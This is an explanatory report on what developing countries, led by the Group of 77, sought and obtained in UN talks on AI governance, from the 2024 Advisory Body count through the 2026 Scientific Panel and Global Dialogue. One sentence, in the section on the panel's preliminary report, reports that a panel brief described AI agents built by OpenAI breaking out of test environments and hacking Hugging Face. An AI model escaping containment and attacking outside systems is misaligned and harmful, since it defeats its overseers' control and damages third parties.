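# What developing countries have asked for in UN talks on AI governance, and what they have obtained

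## What does it mean that 118 countries were outside the main AI initiatives?

Since 2023 developing countries have asked the United Nations for a say in how the world governs artificial intelligence, and for money and technology to build their own capacity to use it. Governance here covers anything from voluntary principles to treaties and technical standards. Most of the early international texts on AI came from outside the UN, from groups of states that chose their own members. In September 2024 a UN advisory group reported that 118 of the 193 UN member states had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives.

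### The UN, the Group of 77 and the Advisory Body

Developing countries bring their demands to the UN partly because they hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote. The Group of 77 (G77), which 77 developing countries founded in 1964, now has more than 130 members and negotiates as a bloc with China. Its members make up over two thirds of the Assembly, enough to pass any resolution if they all vote together.

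A resolution on AI, however, is only a recommendation. It carries political weight, but no state breaks the law by ignoring it, and companies have no duties under it. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself. It sets the budget, which members must pay, and can create new bodies. Only the Security Council can impose obligations on every member, and any of its five permanent members can block it. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The Secretary-General, who runs the UN's administration, can appoint advisers, publish proposals and bring governments together, but cannot make rules for them.

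In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) for twelve months. According to the United Nations, its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika of Google. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, as well as academics, officials and campaigners such as Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, and Nighat Dad, who runs a digital rights group in Pakistan. All members served in a personal capacity, so no government had to endorse what they wrote, and their work was not a G77 document.

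Their final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), contains seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel of independent experts, to report every year on what AI can do and what risks it brings.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year at the UN, for governments and other interested parties.
3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and find the gaps.
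4. A capacity development network, to link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data.
5. A global fund for AI, to pay for these things in countries that cannot obtain them otherwise.
6. A global AI data framework, to set common definitions and principles for training data.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the rest.

The members also had a mandate to consider a new international agency for AI. They decided not to recommend one for now, having found little support among governments for an expensive new organisation.

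### How the Advisory Body counted

The sample covers seven texts or negotiations from 2019 to May 2024, all outside the UN and spanning more than one region. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. A month later the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles that, according to the OECD, drew on them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, ran a drafting group for an AI treaty from 2022 to 2024. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments formed in 2020, issued a ministerial declaration in 2022, and ministers of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, issued a statement in 2023. The other two texts are from the first international AI safety summits, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration of May 2024.

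A country counted as "party" to an initiative if its government had endorsed the text, which is a looser standard than the legal one. The Council of Europe treaty did not open for signature until 5 September 2024, two weeks before the Advisory Body published, so membership of the drafting group was enough. Argentina, Costa Rica and Peru were counted on this basis, though the Council of Europe's list does not show them as signatories. The European Union is the only party in the legal sense on that list.

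The Advisory Body published the totals and named only the seven countries at the top. The other names in this table come from comparing the membership and signature lists, using GPAI's 2022 members in place of the signatories of its declaration. The resulting totals match the Advisory Body's in every row.

| Initiatives joined | Number of states | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
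| 6 | 2 | Australia, Türkiye |
| 5 | 5 | Israel, Mexico, Netherlands, Republic of Korea, Spain |
| 4 | 7 | Argentina, Brazil, India, Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| 3 | 10 | Chile, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, among others |
| 2 | 23 | China, Kenya and Norway, among others |
| 1 | 21 | Egypt, Russia and San Marino, among others |
| 0 | 118 | Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Viet Nam, among others |

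Kenya, for example, was part of two of the seven initiatives. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists it among the Bletchley countries, and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists it among the signatories. Kenya is not an OECD member, nor was it one of the eight non-members that had adhered to the AI Principles by December 2023, according to the OECD (2024). It has no seat of its own in the G20 or the G7, took no part in drafting the Council of Europe treaty and did not belong to GPAI. China was also part of only two, the G20 and Bletchley, because it did not sign in Seoul.

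These totals depend on which texts the Advisory Body counted. It left out UN texts, namely the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, one on trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one on capacity-building. The Assembly adopted the resolution on trustworthy AI unanimously, so including it would have reduced the number of absent states to zero. Leaving out UN texts is reasonable for measuring who gets into the smaller groups, but it means the 118 cannot be cited as countries with no part in any international text on AI.

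Membership of a regional union did not count either. This lowers some EU states' scores but puts none of them among the 118, since all were in the Council of Europe's drafting group. The effect on Africa is much larger. The African Union took a permanent seat in the G20 in 2023, and if that seat had counted for all its members, the 118 would have fallen to 70. The Advisory Body had a fair reason not to count the seat, because the G20 adopted its AI principles four years before the African Union joined.

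Only seven governments could join the G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have a perfect score. Australia and Türkiye would also have perfect scores if the statement were excluded. Sixteen states, including Albania, Monaco and San Marino, count as participants only because of the Council of Europe's drafting group. Without that group, 134 countries would have joined none of the initiatives, instead of 118.

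### What the figure supports

All 29 states in the UN's Western European and Others Group had joined at least one initiative, and so had every state in the Eastern European Group except Belarus. The other countries that had joined none were 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 48 of the 54 in Africa. The six African states that had joined at least one were Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. Replacing one of the initiatives in the count with another would change the result for a few countries but would not close the regional gap.

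Some G77 members are not among the 118, though, including Argentina, Brazil, India and Singapore. Each of these four took part in four initiatives, twice as many as Norway.

The count measures signatures, which are a poor guide to influence. China, by most reckonings the second AI power in the world, scores half as much as Ireland. The seven texts were also not seven separate chances to take part, since the G20 principles grew out of the OECD's and the Seoul meeting was a sequel to Bletchley. A country could score zero because it was excluded or because it did not sign up. The G7 and the G20 are closed groups and the UK government chose whom to invite to Bletchley, but non-members can adhere to the OECD principles, as Egypt and Peru did. Some of the 118 may have had no interest in doing so, or no officials to spare for it. In a footnote, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI doubts that openness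 to later adherents can deliver representation fast enough.

A draft slide version of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* puts nine of the 118 absent countries among the "top-60 AI nations", without identifying the ranking or the nine. The final text mentions only uneven representation "even of leading AI nations". If the draft's figure is right, nine countries with sizeable AI sectors had no part in any of the seven texts, but the other 109 ranked lower or not at all, so the small groups already included most of the countries where AI work was going on.

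UN offices have sometimes overstated what the number shows. The Advisory Body wrote that 118 countries were parties to none of the *sampled* initiatives. Its press release of 19 September 2024, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), called the same countries "missing entirely". The following April, UN Geneva (2025) described them as "missing from global AI governance discussions altogether". The last description is wrong, because all of them had seats in the General Assembly when it passed the two AI resolutions of 2024. UN Geneva was reporting on the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, which had reprinted the 2024 count with its wording nearly unchanged.

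No recount seems to have appeared since, but a new one would give different results. In February 2025, The Wire reported, 61 countries backed the final statement of the Paris AI summit, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. If that text were added, those two countries would no longer have joined every initiative counted. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 would have a larger effect on the number of absent states. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that 89 countries and the EU endorsed the summit's declaration. Only 75 states had joined any of the seven earlier texts, so at least 14 of the 89 must have come from the 118. The partial list in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) includes Iran, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Sri Lanka and Tanzania, and a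 ministry statement in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) adds Bangladesh and Guatemala. Counting New Delhi would reduce the number of absent states to 104 or fewer. Such a large drop from one host's broad declaration suggests that a signature proves little.

### From absence to unfairness

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI uses the count to argue that equity requires giving more countries a meaningful part in decisions about AI governance. AI and its effects cross borders, so if a few developers and the countries that host them decide how to govern it, they impose those effects on most people without giving them any say, which the body's members call "deeply unfair". As examples of what goes wrong when most countries are left out, the members list subjects that the major initiatives have neglected, including access to computing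 power, training data, capacity-building and the use of AI in armed conflict. On practical grounds, they add that gaps in the rules' coverage encourage countries to compete by lowering standards, and that any future ban would need worldwide support to be enforceable.

UNCTAD adds that many of the absent countries already supply the industry with rare-earth metals and content moderators. They suffer harm from mining and poor working conditions that a group of importing countries may never discuss. Small countries also often lack the economic power to regulate AI companies on their own, as large countries can.

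The complaint about neglected subjects is only partly true of the later texts. The AI Seoul Summit ministers promised support for capacity-building and linguistic diversity and encouraged developing countries to take part in joint efforts, but they committed no money to any of this.

One argument for small groups is that they act faster. The Advisory Body partly accepts this, calling selectivity "understandable at an early stage", and cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money-laundering, as a nimble body whose methods AI governance could borrow. The record on AI is less clear. The United States and China endorsed a common text on the dangers of the most capable models at Bletchley within a year of ChatGPT's release, but the General Assembly passed its first AI resolution less than five months later. The two texts differ more in content than in timing,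 since the Assembly's is about sustainable development and covers severe risks in much less depth.

The same defender would say that many absent countries were never affected. Apart from the Council of Europe treaty, none of the seven texts binds anyone, so a state that stayed outside lost no legal right. Some of the commitments would not have applied to it anyway. In Seoul the ministers accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", and most of the 118 have no such developers. But the ministers also accepted a role in managing the risks of models that are merely available in their countries, which concerns nearly every state.

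The reply is convincing about the texts as they stand, but less so about what they may become. The OECD's principles became the basis of the G20's within a month, and failing to comply with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations now damages a state's reputation, even if it did not help write them. If AI principles gain force in the same way, countries that were absent from the drafting will have a legitimate grievance. To show that this is happening, someone would have to go beyond counting signatures and trace wording from the seven texts into procurement rules, technical standards or aid conditions that absent countries later had to accept.

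## What did the Group of 77 seek in the Global Digital Compact, and how united was it?

All 118 absent countries could take part in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, which were open to every UN member. The Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital technology that covers internet access, data and human rights online as well as AI. The General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider declaration. Two ambassadors, known as co-facilitators, wrote the drafts. One was from Sweden, and the other was from Rwanda in 2023 and Zambia in 2024. The G77 spoke through its chair, which was Cuba in 2023 and Uganda in 2024.

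### What the group asked for

A Cuban diplomat delivered the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023) on 25 May 2023, at a session on AI and other emerging technologies. The group suggested that the Compact could "explore the possibility" of norms, principles and regulatory standards for AI, with developing countries participating effectively. It also wanted governments to consider an international technology framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies. Most of the statement concerned unequal access to technology, and it barely mentioned the dangers of AI.

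In September 2023 the group's leaders met in Havana and adopted a declaration on science, technology and innovation. The text did not mention AI, according to *Havana declaration* by Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory. Digital Watch suggests that the leaders may have feared AI would distract from the digital divide. This is a guess, though it would fit the emphasis of the May statement.

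Uganda was more specific, making five demands across its two main statements. It delivered the first, the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), on 12 February. The second, on 5 April, responded to the first full draft and is recorded in an automatic transcript, Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024).

The group wanted an intergovernmental process under the UN. It welcomed contributions from companies and civil society, but insisted that the talks remain "Member State driven", that all countries take a full and equal part in decisions on AI governance, and that the UN have the leading role. On internet governance, however, it accepted a multistakeholder approach in which participants keep to their "respective roles and responsibilities". That phrase comes from the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process of 2003 to 2005, which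 left public policy to governments.

Uganda used its strongest language on technology transfer. The group wanted it in every part of the Compact and on favourable terms. In April it objected to phrases in the draft such as "voluntary" and "mutually agreed terms", which leave the owner of a technology free to refuse. It called this hedging unacceptable because it went further than the 2030 Agenda, the UN's existing development plan.

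The group was vaguer on financing. It asked for "means of implementation", a UN term for money, technology and capacity-building, and said developing countries would need support to carry out their commitments. It did not ask for an AI fund in either its May 2023 or its February 2024 statement. The co-facilitators included one in their draft, along with a scientific panel and a dialogue, and said they had drawn on the Advisory Body's work and other contributions.

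On sovereignty, the group wanted the Compact to confirm that states may set their own rules for internet use and govern the digital sphere within their borders. It also opposed "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions that states impose without Security Council authorization. Cuba and Iran, both under US sanctions, had an obvious interest in opposing such measures.

The group's last demand was to use existing bodies. In February it complained that the co-facilitators were already planning new review mechanisms. In April it argued that, given their cost and the UN's shortage of money, new mechanisms should be discussed only if they filled a gap or strengthened existing arrangements. It called the proposals on AI "a good basis", so its doubts were mainly about the mechanisms for reviewing the Compact. But it had endorsed a test that richer governments were about to apply to the AI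 bodies too.

### The case for existing forums and against a new fund

At the April meeting the United States argued that any recommendation for UN governance of AI should rest on rigorous analysis and not duplicate existing work. It pointed to programmes at UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, and to the development banks' investments in internet access. The United Kingdom asked for "compelling evidence" that new funds, platforms and structures were necessary. Canada was "deeply concerned" about how many were proposed and the contributions they would require, and Japan wanted to see what existing institutions could do before creating more.

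Switzerland wanted a thorough analysis of the gaps before any decision on new AI bodies. Its delegate argued that every additional forum makes the system more complex, and therefore less inclusive for small countries with few officials to send, a point that should have appealed to the G77.

The European Union's version was weaker. It suggested that bodies outside the UN, such as the Global Partnership on AI, might be technically better equipped to help with capacity-building. That may have been true, but most developing countries did not belong to the Global Partnership.

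The proposed fund was voluntary from the start, so these governments were arguing about whether to have one at all, not about whether payments should be compulsory. Opinion did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, speaking for the French-speaking countries' group, which includes France, Canada and Switzerland, proposed a separate voluntary fund to combat digital illiteracy.

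Supporters of multistakeholder governance pointed to the history of the internet, which the United Kingdom said the model had kept open and unfragmented. At a February meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called for a democratic framework with many kinds of participants and denied that human rights come at the expense of sovereignty or development. The model is practical for AI because companies own most of the leading systems, and governments alone cannot speak for those companies. It is less useful to a country that has no such companies and few organisations that can afford to travel to New York.

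### From "establish" to "request"

The table follows the three AI proposals through four United Nations drafts, from April (*Global Digital Compact*, 2024), May (*GDC rev.1*), June (*Global Digital Compact*, 2024) and July (*GDC Rev 3*, 2024), to the adopted *Global Digital Compact*.

| Text | Scientific panel | Dialogue | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | "Establish"; reports every six months and early warnings | "Initiate"; yearly, for outside experts and government AI safety institutes | Secretary-General to "establish" it, with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025 |
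| 15 May | "Establish"; remit widened to other emerging technologies | "Initiate" a contact group of government experts, meeting yearly | "Establish"; $100 million kept |
| 26 June | "Establish"; AI only, yearly reports, balanced geographic representation | "Initiate"; yearly, for member states | "Establish"; no sum |
| 11 July | "Establish"; no timetable for reports | "Initiate"; for governments and all stakeholders, no frequency | "Invite" the Secretary-General to develop financing options |
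| 22 September | "Establish" | "Initiate" | "Request" the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options |

These verbs commit governments to different things. By "committing to establish" the panel, governments promised to create it, though they left the details to a later resolution, in August 2025. They never made as strong a promise about the fund. In the April text, they would have asked the Secretary-General to set it up under his own authority, so he could have opened it without another vote. A request for options requires him only to write a report, and the Assembly only to consider it.

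The panel stayed in the text, but with a smaller role. Under the April and May drafts, it would have helped develop common definitions of AI and methods of assessment. The United Kingdom doubted that seeking common definitions and standards through the UN was the best use of effort. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* noted that the June draft no longer gave the panel this task. Developing countries gained the phrase "balanced geographic representation" in the same draft, and it remained in July.

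The dialogue changed more between drafts. Under the April text, each government would have sent someone from its AI safety institute or an equivalent office, which few developing countries had. The June text was the closest to what the G77 wanted, because member states would meet and other stakeholders would only contribute views. In July, companies and civil society returned as participants, and the meeting moved to the margins of existing UN conferences. The G77 had also asked for the UN to have a "leading" role in governing AI, but the drafts described that role in increasingly modest terms: "central" in April, "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" in July.

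The $100 million figure for the fund was removed from the draft compact in June, and the fund itself was removed in July. Canada and the United Kingdom had questioned new funds in April, but the later negotiations were private, so it is not clear who insisted on the deletion.

The co-facilitators put the July text under a silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless a state objects before a deadline. Veni Markovski of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, reported multiple objections by the 16 July deadline. According to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a bulletin by the internet scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter, more than ten states objected. He names the European Union, the United States, Russia and the G77 among the objectors. He writes that Western governments disliked the proposals for new institutions, among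 other things. The G77 plausibly objected because of the loss of the fund, but this is an inference.

*Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024) reports that the AI governance paragraphs were among those reopened. It does not list the paragraph on financing, but that changed too. The final wording, in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, turns the invitation to the Secretary-General into a request and tells him to take account of the Advisory Body's recommendation for a global fund. It also adds the word "voluntary" and requires the options to complement existing UN funding mechanisms. The G77 thus got the fund back as something to consider, on conditions that suited the donors. The panel and the dialogue were never at the same risk of being dropped. Alexander (2024), writing on a mailing list for internet governance specialists, found both still in the August draft.

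The group made little headway on technology transfer. Surasky quotes a new principle in the July draft that promises to transfer technology to developing countries, but "on mutually agreed terms", the qualification Uganda had complained about. He also notes that a reference to "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means of implementation had been removed. The group did better on sovereignty. The July draft restored a clause on respecting national policies and priorities that had been in the April draft but not the June one.

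### Two resolutions for the same audience

While these talks were under way, the General Assembly passed its two AI resolutions of 2024. According to *Global Digital Compact* (2025) by the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, the Assembly adopted the US-led resolution on trustworthy AI (78/265) on 21 March and the China-led resolution on capacity-building (78/311) on 1 July. Kleinwächter reads both as aimed primarily at the Global South, and China's as meant to prevent an AI divide like the existing digital one.

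This can reasonably be seen as competition for the G77's support. Each government wanted its own text to shape what came next. The United States told the April meeting that the Compact should build on the March consensus. China had argued in February that its Global AI Governance Initiative, launched the previous October, could inform future rules. China was better placed, since it negotiates alongside the G77 and had made the group's own priority the subject of its resolution.

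The resolutions are weaker evidence of which side the bloc favoured, because the Assembly adopted both by consensus and no developing country had to choose between them. Neither seems to have influenced the Compact much. Surasky was surprised to find no reference to either in the July draft.

### Where members spoke for themselves

Most G77 members that took the floor in February and April 2024 first aligned themselves with Uganda, then added points of their own, many of which did not conflict with the group's position. Brazil, speaking for the Portuguese-speaking countries, wanted local languages and content in AI systems. Speaking for itself, it asked for more attention to the environmental effects of digital technology. Bangladesh asked for recognition of the particular needs of the least developed countries (a UN category for the poorest states, which includes Bangladesh) and proposed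 that people who contribute data be fairly compensated. India complained that the section on data flows did not adequately account for data sovereignty.

Members disagreed more seriously about new institutions. Uganda questioned the need for new review mechanisms, but less than three weeks later Bangladesh supported a yearly UN forum to review the Compact. Singapore, speaking for 55 small states, said they wanted an ambitious text and stressed the Advisory Body's recommendations. Costa Rica welcomed the panel, the dialogue and the fund, but asked where governments would make the decisions that the panel and the dialogue were supposed to inform. It wanted a separate body for emerging technologies.

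Other countries were less enthusiastic. China was willing to consider the follow-up proposals but wanted to make full use of existing mechanisms. Viet Nam questioned whether each new follow-up mechanism was necessary and feasible. India "took note" of the proposed panel and funding mechanism, which in diplomatic usage does not commit a government to anything.

The South Centre describes a North-South split in which developed countries favoured a multistakeholder approach and resisted new bodies, while developing countries wanted a multilateral system centred on the UN. This is broadly right about the UN's role, though Colombia spoke up for the multistakeholder model of internet governance. But it oversimplifies the disagreement over new bodies. The G77 also had doubts about them, and the members most in favour were mainly small states, which have the least influence in other forums.

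Surasky also mentions clashes inside the G77 during the closed talks of July and August. He does not name the countries or the issues, so his report adds little to what was already public about the group's differences.

### The vote on 22 September

Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future on the day of its adoption. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024), Russia complained that the negotiations lacked transparency and breached the sovereignty and equality of states. Five G77 members (Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela) co-sponsored the amendment, as did Belarus.

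The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the 54 African states, responded with a motion not to vote on the amendment. WHEC's *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reports that the motion passed with 143 votes in favour and 15 abstentions, and that the Assembly then adopted the Pact by consensus. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, seven countries voted against the motion: Russia and Belarus, which are outside the G77, and Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, which belong to it. Sudan was also one of the African states on whose behalf the Congo had made the motion.

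The vote is poor evidence that the group agreed on AI. Only five of its many members voted against the Congolese motion, even though Russia had appealed to sovereignty, one of the group's own themes. But TASS reports that Russia's complaints concerned disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN's human rights office, and a country could have supported the motion simply to save a package that had taken years to negotiate.

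Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, spoke for the group that day (South Centre, *Statement of the Group of 77 and China*, 2024). She listed an annual AI dialogue among what governments had agreed. The June draft had also called the dialogue annual, but the adopted text sets no frequency. When discussing climate change, she regretted that the Pact fell short on money and technology. She did not mention the AI fund or the financing options that had replaced it.

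Argentina voiced the most prominent dissent within the G77 two days later, from the opposite political direction to Iran. Its president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that his country dissented from the Pact, while attacking what he saw as the UN's attempt to direct how nations live. The South Centre reports that within months, some member states were reluctant to repeat the Compact's language in new resolutions, including one on digital technology for development.

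## Do the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue give developing countries a real say?

The Compact committed governments to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left the details for later. Costa Rica and Spain led eight months of talks to settle them, and Kenya negotiated for the G77. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States forced a vote on a different text at the same meeting but not on this one.

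Neither body can make rules, so developing countries can gain a say through them only by influencing what the experts study and what governments discuss.

### How resolution 79/325 works

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Experts apply through an open call, and governments can nominate candidates. The Secretary-General then picks 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. The Secretary-General has to choose on expertise, while considering the mix of disciplines, geographical and gender balance, and countries' levels of technological development. The resolution sets no quotas for regions or women, but no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.

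Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep disclosing them. A conflict does not disqualify anyone. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public, but it has no such rule for members' disclosures.

The panel's task is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one report a year, with short thematic briefs when it sees a need. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe what happens when a country depends on foreign cloud providers but cannot tell governments what to do about it. It has no right to demand data from companies. The panel and the Dialogue may consider only civilian AI, so they cannot take up the use of AI in armed conflict, one of the subjects the Advisory Body had called neglected.

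The panel presents its report each year at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Dialogue lasts at most two days, alternates between Geneva and New York and takes place alongside an existing UN meeting. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society attend the plenary, which includes a segment for ministers. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary that no government has to endorse.

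### What the G77 wanted that day

Iraq, speaking for the G77 at the resolution's adoption, said the group's priorities were capacity-building "first and foremost", a meaningful role in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework. The resolution partly meets each of them.

Capacity gaps are among the Dialogue's topics, and the Assembly encouraged UN agencies to draw on the work of both bodies when they help countries with AI. But the agencies are to do so "within their respective mandates and resources", so without new money. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments but can choose others.

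The first Dialogue was to produce only a co-chairs' summary. For the second, in 2027, the G77 obtained a requirement that the co-chairs hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, as an input to that year's review of the Compact. This is the closest the resolution comes to a collective decision on AI. However, the Assembly may decide at the same review, about halfway through the first Panel members' terms, whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

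The European Union did better, as the resolution provides for both the scientifically independent panel and the multistakeholder dialogue it had wanted. These needed only the right wording, so they were easier to grant than capacity-building, which needs funding.

### Who sits on the panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men. In March 2026 they elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

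The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* give the nationalities of all 40 members and the places of work of 35. The table counts Ressa as working in the Philippines, where she co-founded the news site Rappler, although she also teaches at Columbia University in New York.

| UN regional group | Member states | Panel members by nationality | Panel members by place of work |
|---|---|---|---|
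| Western European and Others | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 7 |
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Not stated | | | 5 |

Nationals of G77 countries hold 17 seats on the panel and Chinese nationals hold two. Together they make up just under half the panel, while the G77 and China have over two thirds of the Assembly's votes. The panel's members still come from a wider range of countries than the group that wrote the earlier AI texts. Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ethiopia and Uganda, which are among the 118 countries absent from those texts, each have a national on the panel.

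The panel is less balanced by place of work. Four of the eight African members work at universities in Switzerland, Luxembourg, Canada and the United States. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, but the limit does not apply to country of work, so the panel has two US nationals and seven members who work in the United States. How much this matters is debatable. Tegawendé Bissyandé, the professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, and no member represents a government. But a panel with so few people working in African or Latin American institutions will have less first-hand knowledge of running AI systems with scarce computing power and unreliable electricity.

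Four members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or Salesforce. Their knowledge is useful, since companies build most of the leading systems, but the panel has to assess the effects of their employers' products.

The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Consensus broke down because the United States asked for a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine abstained because it saw a potential conflict of interest in the Russian member, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Paraguay also voted against and Tunisia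 also abstained, but the UN's account of the meeting does not record their reasons. Both belong to the G77, whose chair, Uruguay, regretted that a vote was held.

Another 72 states did not vote. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that Russia, China, America's allies and many developing countries voted in favour, so most of the 72 were probably developing countries. They may not have been indifferent, since small missions miss votes and states that fall two years behind with their UN dues can lose their vote. Still, turnout was low for a body that the G77 had spent eight months negotiating.

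### The preliminary report

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and those elsewhere 13. Companies produced 91% of these models. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. A single firm holds at least 80% of the market at several steps: ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC for making leading-edge chips and Nvidia for designing AI chips.

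The panel distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to influence how it develops. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may gain access but lose practical control over standards and safeguards. For example, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards designed for other markets may miss a scam that uses East African mobile money.

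Some of this is better supported than the rest. The panel describes the 118 absent countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions", which overstates what the count shows, much as UN Geneva did. It also acknowledges that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. This seriously limits a body whose mandate is to summarise existing research, because it can say least about the countries with the least research.

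The report was nevertheless useful to the G77. Five days later in Geneva, the group declared that the report confirmed "through scientific evidence" many of the concerns developing countries had raised. The figures were not new, but the G77 could now cite 40 experts, including Americans and Europeans, instead of its own statements. The panel has since begun publishing thematic briefs. One published in September described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Governments without their own AI safety institutes are most likely to need such an account.

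### Two days in Geneva

Opening the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July, Guterres said that "for the first time, every country has a seat at the table" and that 193 nations were stepping through the door together (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Both claims are generous. Every country already had a seat in the General Assembly, and the Co-Chairs' summary counts delegations from only 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, so at least 30 of the 193 seem to have stayed away. The summary also counts more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations.

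Two other sources give higher figures. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation FES, gives around 4,000 participants and also more than 170 countries. These totals may include countries represented only by companies or campaigners. On any of these counts, more than twice as many countries took part as had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives.

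With 163 delegations attending, each had little time to speak. If every delegation had spoken for five minutes, the statements would have taken more than 13 hours, or about two full UN working days, not counting time for the panel's report or thematic discussions.

The G77 had been trying to shape the meeting for months. At the launch in September 2025, it asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes". In January 2026, it wanted the Dialogue's intergovernmental character to determine its format, location and participation. Its strongest statement came in May, when it demanded a role for developing countries in setting AI norms, standards and regulation, and called voluntary approaches insufficient to deal with systemic risks.

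In Geneva, Uruguay spoke for the group and proposed four areas of work: capacity-building as a permanent part of international cooperation, voluntary financing to pay for it, a Dialogue that connects policy discussions with practical partnerships, and better coordination inside the UN. It wanted states to stay at the centre of the process but did not repeat the demand about regulation. It said the Dialogue's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partners. By that test, the Dialogue could succeed without writing any rules, and giving every country equal speaking time would not be enough.

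The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw convergence emerging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
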